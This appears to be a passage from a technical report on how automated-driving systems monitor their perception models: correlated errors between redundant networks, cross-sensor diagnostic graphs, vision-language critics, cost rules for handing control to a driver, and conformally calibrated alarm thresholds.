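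Fridman and colleagues' figures imply that the two networks' errors overlap heavily, although the researchers were surprised that the networks "do not fail the same way". Both networks were wrong on about 20.2% of the images. With individual error rates of 25.2% and 29.0%, they would both have been wrong on only 7.3% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the networks always fail together.

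The large number of labels also helped, because the two networks gave different wrong labels on nearly half of the images that both got wrong, and the disagreement set off the alarm. When there are only two possible answers, such as "signals on" and "signals off", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

For two models that each fail with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is

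P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model misreads one bus in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both misread one bus in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, this rises to about one in 91,000, and with a correlation of 0.6, to about one in 1,700. In the last case, the second model would catch only about 40% of the primary model's errors.

Correlations near 0.6 between two models' errors are common. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on photographs in ten classes. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights barely changed the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate data reduced it from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for the photographs. Statistical tests rejected independence in every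 case.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups by how certain the two networks were. Even for pairs that shared no training data, architecture or initialisation method, the correlation was close to 1 in the most certain group and about 0.25 in the least certain. The most certain group probably contained few errors, so its figure may be unreliable. But the trend weakens the case for using a second model to catch the confident errors that a confidence score misses.

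They then tried training pairs of networks to make different errors. A strong version of this training reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder version slightly improved the pair's combined accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues measured the overlap in another way, using what they call error consistency. It compares how often two observers get the same result (both right or both wrong) with how often they would do so by chance:

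κ = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

In *Arguing Machines*, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had the same result on 86.2% of the images, compared with 60.4% expected by chance, which gives κ = (0.862 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604) = 0.65.

Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. In all three tests, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were. The most consistent pair of networks scored 0.793, despite having quite different designs. On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, ResNet-50's consistency with people was only 0.068, compared with 0.331 between people.

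This result supports handing disagreements to a person. On such pictures, a person's mistakes are almost independent of the network's, so a person may be a better check than another network trained on the same data. But the pictures were deliberately strange, and people and networks were more alike on silhouettes. The person's independence also doesn't help when both networks agree, because no alarm goes off.

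Some shared errors come from the sensor data, and changing the network can't fix those. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify crops and other ground cover in an aerial image with 204 colour bands. They trained each model five times from different random seeds. All ten models misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels every time. In one of the five runs, confusion between two classes accounted for 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every model got wrong. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar in the recorded colours. The evidence comes from one scene, but the washed-out lamps may be a similar case.

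Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best model was mostly right but the weighted vote of all 17 was always wrong. Referring any split to a person would have exposed these disagreements, which a vote hides. On another 1.1% of the questions, no model was right.

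*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate language models were more likely than weak ones to give the same wrong answer. If vision models behave similarly, the errors that remain as the models improve will be harder to catch by comparing two models' outputs.

Shared errors can also appear after deployment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring automated risk decisions, warns that disagreement stays low if a change in the data affects all models alike. It also notes that harmless changes often leave both models' answers the same, so disagreement causes fewer false alarms than single-model signals do.

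### Choosing a more independent second model

Two models tend to make more different errors when they differ in training data or training objective than when they differ only in architecture. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 ImageNet models. They paired a ResNet-50 with models of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting weights. It was higher when they differed in training settings, higher still with a different architecture, and highest with a different training objective or different data.

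Their most different pair was ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN (75.5%), which was trained on a separate large dataset by another method. Combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%, a gain of almost 7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the pair in *Arguing Machines*. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) similarly reports that ResNet-50 and VGG-16, trained on the same images, made more similar errors than two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different images. A likely explanation is that networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data.

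A good second model has to make few errors, as well as different ones from the primary model, because its own errors also set off alarms. Suppose the primary model misreads 1 bus in 1,000, the second model misreads 1 in 100, and their errors are independent. Out of a million buses, the alarm catches 990 of the primary model's 1,000 errors. But it also goes off for 9,990 buses that the primary model read correctly, which is about ten false alarms for every error caught.

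The second model can also use a different sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same driving recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both detectors would miss if their errors were independent.

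| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The camera and lidar detectors' errors are still correlated, but less than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The correlation is about 0.40 over all distances and about 0.16 under 10 metres. The lidar detector found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. It found only 24% of the missed objects beyond 50 metres, because distant objects produce few lidar points as well as few pixels.

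Cao and colleagues stress that the numbers depend on which detectors they used. They also count an object as missed if the detector placed it badly or gave it a low confidence, so a car would still notice some of the "missed" objects. Even so, the two detectors disagreed on 31% of the objects, far too many to show to a person. A usable trigger would have to select the disagreements that matter for the car's next action.

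Using different sensors doesn't protect against every common cause of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a case where it helps, in which sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances correctly. But a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a calibration fault can shift objects to the wrong position while each sensor still appears healthy. The washed-out lamps are a different problem, because radar and lidar can confirm that a large vehicle has stopped ahead but can't show whether its red lights are flashing.

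## What other kinds of second model can watch the first?

A second model that does the same task as the primary model will also make some of the same mistakes. *Arguing Machines* and most of its successors compare two models' outputs on the same task, but the second model can also do a different task. It might predict from the light and weather whether the primary model is likely to fail, or judge whether the car's planned path makes sense on the street it is on.

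### Learned failure predictors

A learned failure predictor is a model whose only task is to predict another model's errors. Engineers build one in four steps.

1. They run the primary model on images whose right answers they know.
2. They label each image as a success or a failure for the primary model.
3. They train a second network to predict this label from the image, or from the primary model's features or output.
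4. In use, they run both networks together and raise an alarm when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a limit.

Rahman and colleagues trace the idea to the years before deep learning, when researchers trained software to predict when another program would estimate a person's pose incorrectly. Later predictors differ mainly in what they output. Some make one prediction for the whole image, some score small patches of it to show where a robot may have missed an obstacle, and others estimate the error in a steering angle.

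Such a predictor can catch confident errors. If the training data contain enough buses that the primary model misread in low sun, the predictor can learn to flag "signals off" as unreliable whenever the sun is low, even when the confidence score is high. It can't learn this without such failures in the data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. A predictor whose training examples of failure all came from rain and darkness may well classify a clear picture of that truck as safe. Retraining the primary model also changes its errors, so the predictor can go out of date.

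Salvi and colleagues compared their rule-based monitor with several other predictors, including a neural network. The primary model was YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, running on images from car cameras. The researchers trained the predictors on 6,127 images and tested them on roughly 2,300 others. All of the predictors used the conditions in each image, such as weather and contrast, rather than the image itself. Below, a dangerous miss is an image in which the detector failed to find a stopped car ahead, and all figures are shares of the test images.

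| Predictor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Rule-based monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but raised a false alarm on 77% of the images. A random alarm that went off equally often would have caught about 77% of the misses. The rule-based monitor raised few false alarms but caught none of the misses, although the paper's abstract claims that it increased safety more than the alternatives. The test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, so one or two images could change how the monitors rank.

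These results mostly show that weather and contrast provide little information about whether the detector has missed a particular car. Predictors that use the detector's internal features, like the monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues tested on pictures of people, have more information, but they also depend more closely on the model they are supposed to check.

### Consistency checks across sensors

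A car with several sensors can check whether their outputs are consistent. If the camera detector reports a clear road and the lidar detector reports an object 40 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) use a diagnostic graph to find the faulty output. Some points in the graph represent possible faults, such as the camera missing an object. The others mainly represent tests, each of which compares two outputs. Lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail. The software then looks for the faults that best explain which tests passed and which failed.

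Suppose a radar also covers the spot 40 metres ahead and reports an object there. The three tests then come out as follows.

| Outputs compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Fail |
| Camera and radar | Fail |
| Lidar and radar | Pass |

A single fault in the camera output explains all three results. The alternative is that the lidar and the radar both reported an object that isn't there. If each output is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that the camera is the faulty one is

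0.05 × 0.95² / (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²) = 0.95

Without the radar, the probability would be 50%. The third source helps less if it shares errors with one of the others. If lidar and radar errors had a correlation of 0.4, the probability would fall from 95% to about 69%.

Antonante and colleagues tried this in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module combines their results. For each pair of these four outputs, three separate tests compare the number of objects, their positions (with a tolerance of 2.5 metres) and their types, which makes 18 tests in total. The tests need only these outputs.

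The graph can also include comparisons over time. An object that was ahead of the car 0.3 seconds ago should still be there unless it has moved out of view, so the software can compare each detector's output with its previous output. In Antonante and colleagues' tests, adding these comparisons raised the best method's share of correct fault reports from about 90% to 97%.

They also calculated how many simultaneous faults the tests can identify with certainty. If every test fails whenever either of its two outputs is wrong, the software can identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test can pass when both outputs are wrong in the same way, the number drops to three. If a test can pass no matter what is wrong, the number drops to zero, and the software can only estimate which faults are likely.

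The best version learned from examples how often each test misses a fault or fails without one. It classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, but a crude rule that always attributed the error to the less reliable sensor scored 92.4%. The crude rule was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. An alarm on any failed test was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the learned version, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. So a car that only has to detect when to stop may not need the more complicated method. The diagnosis is more useful to engineers who want to know what to repair.

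In a separate simulated scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the software identified the camera output as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second, and full braking would have stopped it in 1.4 seconds. In ten repeats at different times of day and in different weather, the warning came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

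The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and the lidar detector missed it as well. The camera and lidar outputs now agreed, so the test passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding a rule that an object is unlikely to have disappeared just because it left one sensor's view. Without such a rule, a car that cancels its braking as soon as the alarm stops could still hit the deer.

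### Several layers of checks

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines checks for disagreement and unfamiliar scenes with a simpler backup system in a layered design.

Several perception models run at the same time, and a function monitor compares their lists of objects. The monitor considers only objects inside a zone around the car, because disagreements about distant or irrelevant objects would set off constant alarms. The zone grows with the car's speed and bends with its steering angle. If one model's output differs too much from the others, a voter excludes it, and the car combines the remaining outputs.

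An anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data, partly with the autoencoders described earlier. This covers cases where the models all agree because none of them is prepared for the scene. When the monitor finds such a scene, the car is supposed to switch to a backup that doesn't use machine learning. The backup groups nearby lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules about size and shape, with rectangles counted as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. That is enough for the car to stop or drive slowly. If the car can't resolve the problem, it alerts a human operator in a control centre. Either monitor also starts a recording for later training.

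The researchers evaluated only two staged scenes, both in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, and judged them qualitatively, though the abstract reports "extensive vehicle testing".

In one scene, a box with a poster of a car attached to it stood in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera model labelled the poster a truck, the lidar model did not label it a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The car ran only these two models, so the scene could not test the voter, which needs a majority.

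In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. This demonstrates the whole cycle neatly, but a model should do well on a scene it was trained on. Aslam and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the switch to the backup, and they give no rates of missed failures or false alarms, so the design is plausible but not yet tested as a safety system.

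### Vision-language models as critics

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its training data is far more varied than a driving dataset, so it may handle scenes for which the primary model has no category. Researchers have used such models to judge scenes, planned paths and driving behaviour.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, used Cosmos-Reason1, an NVIDIA model with about seven billion parameters, to assess the driving scene. The short form of their prompt tells the model to decide whether the scene violates normal driving expectations and to answer only "Anomaly" or "Normal". An alarm would hand the car to a separate fail-safe system.

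The unoptimised version needed about 25 seconds per image, and more efficient software cut this to about half a second. At 35 miles an hour, a car covers 8 metres in that time. This delay may be acceptable for a hazard that develops over several seconds, but the accuracy was low. On photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, a version with compressed weights found 47% of the damaged ones, and 83% of its alarms were right. On video, the same type of compression reduced the share of anomalies detected to 10.6%.

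Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, instead draw the car's planned path on the camera image and ask a vision-language model whether the path is safe. In their simulated test, a path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. One model flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths, and another only 39.1%.

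To catch more of them, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's internal features and set its alarm limit with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose engineers have 99 example paths that led to collisions and are willing to miss 10% of such paths. They sort the examples from most to least suspicious and set the limit at position

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

A new unsafe path then has at least a 90% chance of setting off the alarm, if it comes from the same mix of situations as the examples. Marques and colleagues also give more weight to examples that resemble the current scene. The test scenarios were new, so the guarantee did not strictly apply, but the two monitors still came close to 90%.

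*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a vision-language model to judge what the car has done. Braking for a stop sign is usually right, but it is wrong if the sign is part of a billboard advertisement. The monitor first receives the early part of a video and outputs what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a description of the car's actual movement and checks whether it matches that output. The researchers tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips and compared it with asking the same model for a verdict in one step.

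| Critic | Failures flagged | False alarms on normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adejumo and colleagues, one step | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Adejumo and colleagues, two steps | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen model, plain answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen model, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos model, plain answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos model, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

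The two groups used different tests, so their rows can't be compared directly. Still, every method that caught more failures also raised more false alarms. About 16% of the paths in Marques and colleagues' test were unsafe, far more than on a real road. If one planned path in 1,000 were unsafe, the calibrated Qwen monitor would raise nearly 580 false alarms for every unsafe path it caught.

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor is too slow to prevent an accident, though it could sort recordings afterwards. In a variant of the two-step test, half of the answers took longer than 47 seconds, even on a data-centre processor. A car at 35 miles an hour would travel more than 700 metres in that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it was supposed to prevent.

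A second model can save time by working without text. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) use a large vision model only to turn parts of each image into features, which they compare with stored features from normal scenes. In simulation, their best version performed about as well as GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and also located the anomaly in the image.

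Researchers have also given these models narrower tasks. In *VeriFuse* (2026), a vision-language model chooses between a car's detections and those from roadside sensors, or names an error that ordinary software then corrects. The model can't restore an object that every detector missed, and it is still too slow for hard real-time control. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. False alarms were common, and some unsafe paths matched the reasoning perfectly. For example, a driving model could wrongly write that a bus's lights are off and then plan to drive past it.

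### How the designs compare

| Design | Independence from the primary model | Delay | What an alarm explains | What checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned failure predictor | Low, since it learns from the primary model's past errors | Short if the predictor is small | That a failure is likely, and sometimes in which conditions | Tests on labelled failures, repeated after each retraining |
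| Diagnostic graph | Depends on how separate the sensors are | Under 4 milliseconds for most versions, once the detectors have finished | Which output is wrong, and whether the number, position or type of objects is at fault | Measured error rates for each test |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Higher, with several models and a backup without machine learning | Not measured | Which models disagree, or that the scene is unfamiliar | Fixed rules in the backup, which engineers can inspect |
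| Vision-language critic | Different training data, but often the same camera | From half a second to more than 47 seconds | A reason in words, which may be wrong | Tests before use |

The last column is the hardest to fill. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity a key property of safety monitors, because a simple monitor is easier to make reliable. A diagnostic graph is fairly simple, since an engineer can read each of its tests in a line or two. A vision-language model with billions of parameters is usually more complicated than the detector it checks. *BetterCheck* (2025) found that such models overlook traffic objects and invent others, and concluded that the models need safeguards of their own. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a programme of tests before a car maker uses such a model, in addition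 to monitoring on the road.

On present evidence, fast and simple checks are better suited to triggering the brakes, and vision-language models to questions that can wait. The simple checks can't help with the washed-out lamps, but a vision-language model might still work out that the lights are on from the extended stop arms and the children at the door. Adejumo and colleagues tested this kind of failure, in which a car doesn't react to a real hazard that looks unusual. They give separate figures for one variant of their monitor, which caught 19 of 40 cases.

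## When should an alarm become a handover?

An alarm means the primary model may be wrong. The decision to hand over to a person also depends on how likely the person is to do better, how serious an error would be and how disruptive the interruption would be.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, given that the alarm has gone off, and q the chance that the person errs after taking over. C is the cost of an error, and c is the cost of the handover itself, such as the delay and the demand on the person's attention. If the machine carries on, the expected cost is p × C. If the person takes over, it is q × C + c. Handing over pays when

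p × C > q × C + c, which is the same as p − q > c/C

Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as a handover, so c/C is 0.01, and the person errs in 5% of handovers, so q is 0.05. In the invented example with 1,000 buses, the high limit led to 26 alarms, 6 of them for real errors, so p was 0.23. Then p − q is about 0.18, well above 0.01, and handing over is clearly worthwhile. With the low limit, only 9 of 159 alarms were for real errors, so p was 0.057. Then p − q is 0.007, slightly below 0.01, and handing over is not quite worthwhile.

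Lowering the limit added 133 alarms, and only 3 of them were for real errors. For these extra alarms, p is about 0.023, which is below the average for all alarms and less than half of q. Handing over control on them would therefore create more errors than it removed, even if handovers had no other drawback. A designer considering a lower limit should apply the rule to the extra alarms alone.

The rule also assumes that all errors cost the same. If the machine's errors cost C_m and the person's cost C_h, handing over pays when

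p × C_m > q × C_h + c

A person who wrongly overrules "signals off" usually just waits behind a parked bus. If the person's errors were all of this kind and a tenth as bad as driving past boarding children, the 133 extra alarms would be worth handing over after all, because 0.023 − 0.005 = 0.018, which is more than 0.01. Changing how bad each error is assumed to be can therefore reverse the decision, even if the perception system stays the same.

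How much harm an error can do also depends on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Dreossi and colleagues on a car's obstacle detector, whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. The same uncertain detection of a bus might justify a handover if the bus is just ahead, but not if it is on the far side of a divided road.

### Requests that come too late

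The person is more likely to err when less time is left. The values of q below are invented, and a real system would need measured takeover times. The alarm is right 40% of the time in every row, and c/C is still 0.01.

| Time left | q | p − q | Does handing over pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.04 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 6 seconds | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 3 seconds | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1 second | 0.80 | −0.40 | No |

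With one second left, the alarm is as accurate as it was with ten, but the machine is now more likely than the person to make the right decision. Handing over no longer helps once q reaches 0.39, so the designer can treat that moment as the deadline for asking the person. Waiting can also help, because a closer view of the bus may settle the question without anyone's help.

A late handover request can do harm even when the machine is certainly wrong, if the machine stops doing something useful to make the request. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with an experimental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had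 added "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It delayed planned braking for one second while the car alerted the safety driver and handed control to her.

The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 mph. At that speed, a car covers more than 17 metres in a second. The alarm was justified, but q was close to 1 by then, and the car issued the request instead of braking, which could at least have made the impact less severe. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

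### Why rare failures produce many false alarms

The rule needs p, the share of alarms that are right, and this depends heavily on how often the machine fails. Let r be the share of the time in which a failure is near, s the share of that time in which the alarm goes off, and f the share of the remaining time in which it goes off anyway. Then

p = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

The steering experiment by Fridman and colleagues provides real numbers. They reported an average error rate of 9.6% in a test that drew equally on disengagement periods and other driving. On the road, disengagements are much rarer:

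- 420 hours of driving contain 1,512,000 seconds.
- 6,500 disengagements, with a window of six seconds each, account for 39,000 of those seconds.
- If the alarm misses 9.6% of the seconds in these windows, it is on for 35,256 of them.
- If it also goes off in 9.6% of the other 1,473,000 seconds, that adds 141,408 seconds of false alarms.

Only 20% of the alarm seconds would fall near a disengagement. The driver would get about 337 seconds of false alarms an hour. If each false alarm lasted five seconds, that would be about 67 separate alarms an hour, compared with 15 or 16 disengagements.

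This calculation assumes that the two error rates are equal, but Fridman and colleagues give only their average. It also assumes that all the disengagements happened within the 420 hours, that their windows don't overlap, and that the error rates from the test hold for ordinary driving.

Not every disengagement is a failure, either. Suppose only one in ten disengagements followed a real mistake, and the alarm works equally well whether or not there was one. Then only about 2% of the alarm seconds would be near a real mistake. With q at 5%, handing over on every alarm would add errors.

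As failures become rarer, the same alarm becomes less useful.

| How often failures occur | Share of time near a failure | Share of alarm time that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly sampled test | 50% | 90% |
| All 6,500 disengagements | 2.6% | 20% |
| One an hour | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| One in 100 hours | 0.0017% | 0.016% |

For the alarm to be right half the time it is on, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 9.6% to 2.4% for the disengagements, and to 0.15% for one failure an hour. As the primary model improves and fails less often, the false-alarm rate has to fall too, so an alarm that was good enough for last year's model may be wrong most of the time it is on with this year's.

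### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in which part of the cost rule they measure and in how much time they leave.

| Trigger | Time it usually leaves | Typical false alarm | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Little, since the object must be in view | A dim object that the model read correctly | Slow down and look again |
| Disagreement between models | Little, for the same reason | An error by the second model | Slow down, and ask a person if there is time |
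| Leaving the operational design domain | Minutes if the map shows the boundary, none in sudden fog | Light rain that the model can handle | Planned handover, or a stop |
| Sensor fault | Depends on whether other sensors still work | Dirt outside the important part of the image | Use another sensor and slow down |
| Predicted collision | A few seconds | A road user who changes course | Brake |
| Unavailable or inattentive person | Depends on the traffic | A glance at a mirror | Alert the person, then slow down or stop |

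Low confidence and disagreement are signs that p is high, but they don't show whether the error matters. Aslam and colleagues partly address this by drawing a zone around the car and by basing the permitted differences between models on an analysis of possible hazards.

A boundary of the design domain is the best trigger for a planned handover, because a car can often identify it in advance from the map. But driving conditions predict the model's errors only roughly. Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitoring effective when engineers can define the domain clearly and the model is reliably right inside it. They also describe a failure predictor by Kuhn and colleagues that learns to forecast disengagements from the images and vehicle data that preceded earlier ones. Such a forecast might leave more time for the driver to take over than a check of the current image.

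A sensor fault affects people differently depending on where they are. When water covers the camera, a driver can still look through the windscreen, so q may stay low. But a remote assistant who depends on the same camera may have no better view than the model.

A predicted collision is the trigger most closely related to harm, but by the time a collision is likely, a person may have no time to act. It therefore suits automatic braking better than a takeover request.

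The person's state changes q rather than p. If the driver is asleep, a handover request is nearly useless however good the alarm is, so the car has to act on its own. The driver's state should therefore also affect when the other triggers fire. A Level 3 car that detects a driver looking away for a long time could request a handover earlier or slow down sooner.

### Requiring an alarm to last

Many false alarms are brief, so designers often make a trigger wait until the suspicious condition has lasted for some time. Suppose that the steering alarm has to stay on for three seconds in a row. If each second were independent, the share of normal driving that passed this test by chance would fall from 9.6% to

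0.096³ = 0.09%

That is about three times an hour. The chance of a true alarm near a disengagement would also fall, but only from 90% for one given second to 0.904³ = 74% for all three.

False alarms in consecutive seconds aren't independent, because a worn lane marking or a long shadow can cause errors for several seconds. Waiting for two more seconds would therefore reduce false alarms by much less than if they were independent, but it would certainly delay the handover. At 35 mph, the car travels 31 metres in that time, and q rises.

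A strict timer also has trouble with objects that flicker, appearing and disappearing between video frames. Ferreira and colleagues mention a monitor that treats this flickering as a sign of error. If the timer restarts whenever a pedestrian disappears, the pedestrian may never stay visible long enough to set off the alarm.

Adding up the evidence across frames avoids this. In the steering trigger used by Fridman and colleagues, a frame in which the two steering angles agree doesn't erase the earlier differences. The trigger also reacts faster to large differences. If the angles suddenly differ by 10 degrees, the total passes the threshold after 11 frames, or about 0.4 seconds, compared with 26 frames, or almost 0.9 seconds, for a difference of 4 degrees.

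The right delay depends on the response. A car can ease off the accelerator at the first sign of trouble, because doing so on a false alarm does almost no harm, and it can wait longer before disturbing the driver. Emergency braking can do harm when it is unnecessary, which is why Uber's engineers delayed it. But a second of delay is far more dangerous in an emergency than in a planned handover. In that second, a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have slowed by almost 16 mph.

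### Conformal warning thresholds

Marques and colleagues set the limit for their path monitors using conformal calibration, which guarantees that an alarm will miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to a system that warns drivers about other vehicles.

1. They collect past situations that became dangerous and score each by what the system could have known beforehand, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car.
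2. They sort the n distances from shortest to longest and, for a permitted miss rate of ε, take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the limit.
3. In use, the system raises an alarm whenever the predicted distance is no greater than the limit.

With 19 examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th distance is 14 metres, the system warns at any predicted distance up to 14 metres.

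This works because a new dangerous situation from the same mix as the 19 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted. The system misses it only in place 19 or 20, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%. The distance predictions don't have to be accurate. The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new situations is equally likely.

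To guarantee a miss rate of ε, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 dangerous examples, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 999 for one in 1,000. With fewer, it can keep the guarantee only by raising many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that with n dangerous examples, a method that uses only the order of the scores must give false alarms in at least 1 − (n + 1) × ε of safe situations. With 9 examples and a 5% miss rate, that is at least half of safe situations.

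#### A test on recorded driving

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft. An existing model predicted where other road users would go. The safety score was the distance to those road users, adjusted so that users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer than users to the side. The researchers drew one trajectory from each scene because trajectories within a scene resemble each other. The calibration sets contained only about 50 to 70 dangerous examples.

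Over 100 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. These are strong results for so few examples, but the researchers mixed all the recordings before dividing them, so the calibration and test data came from the same conditions by design. The test also used recordings, so no driver received a warning.

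A second test shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the score. The system had to predict whether a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, it raised false alarms on 11% of the successful attempts. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to 90% to 95% of the successful attempts.

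#### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits the share of dangers that pass without an alarm. The cost rule uses p, the share of alarms that are right, which also depends on how common danger is. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a system catches 95% of dangers but gives false alarms in 1% of safe situations, only about 9% of its alarms are right. A designer therefore still has to apply the cost rule to check whether an alarm justifies a handover.

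The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular set of 19 examples may produce a limit that misses far more than it should. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a paper on camera-based fire alarms, mentions a stricter method by Tong and colleagues that keeps the error rate below a chosen level with high probability. To be 95% sure that a limit misses at most 5% of dangers, an engineer needs at least 59 independent examples rather than 19.

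A system can also miss more dangers in some conditions than in others. One that misses 5% overall might miss 2% in dry weather and 20% in rain. Luo and colleagues add that misses may be correlated, which matters little to a driver who rarely meets danger but more to a company with a large fleet.

Finally, the warning may come too late. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated alarms for small drones using flights that a person had stopped as unsafe. Their guarantee covers a whole flight, but it counts an alarm as a success even if it sounds only at the moment the person would have stopped the drone. To get earlier warnings, they suggest marking a moment several steps before the failure as the unsafe one. An engineer could set that moment according to how long a person needs to take over.

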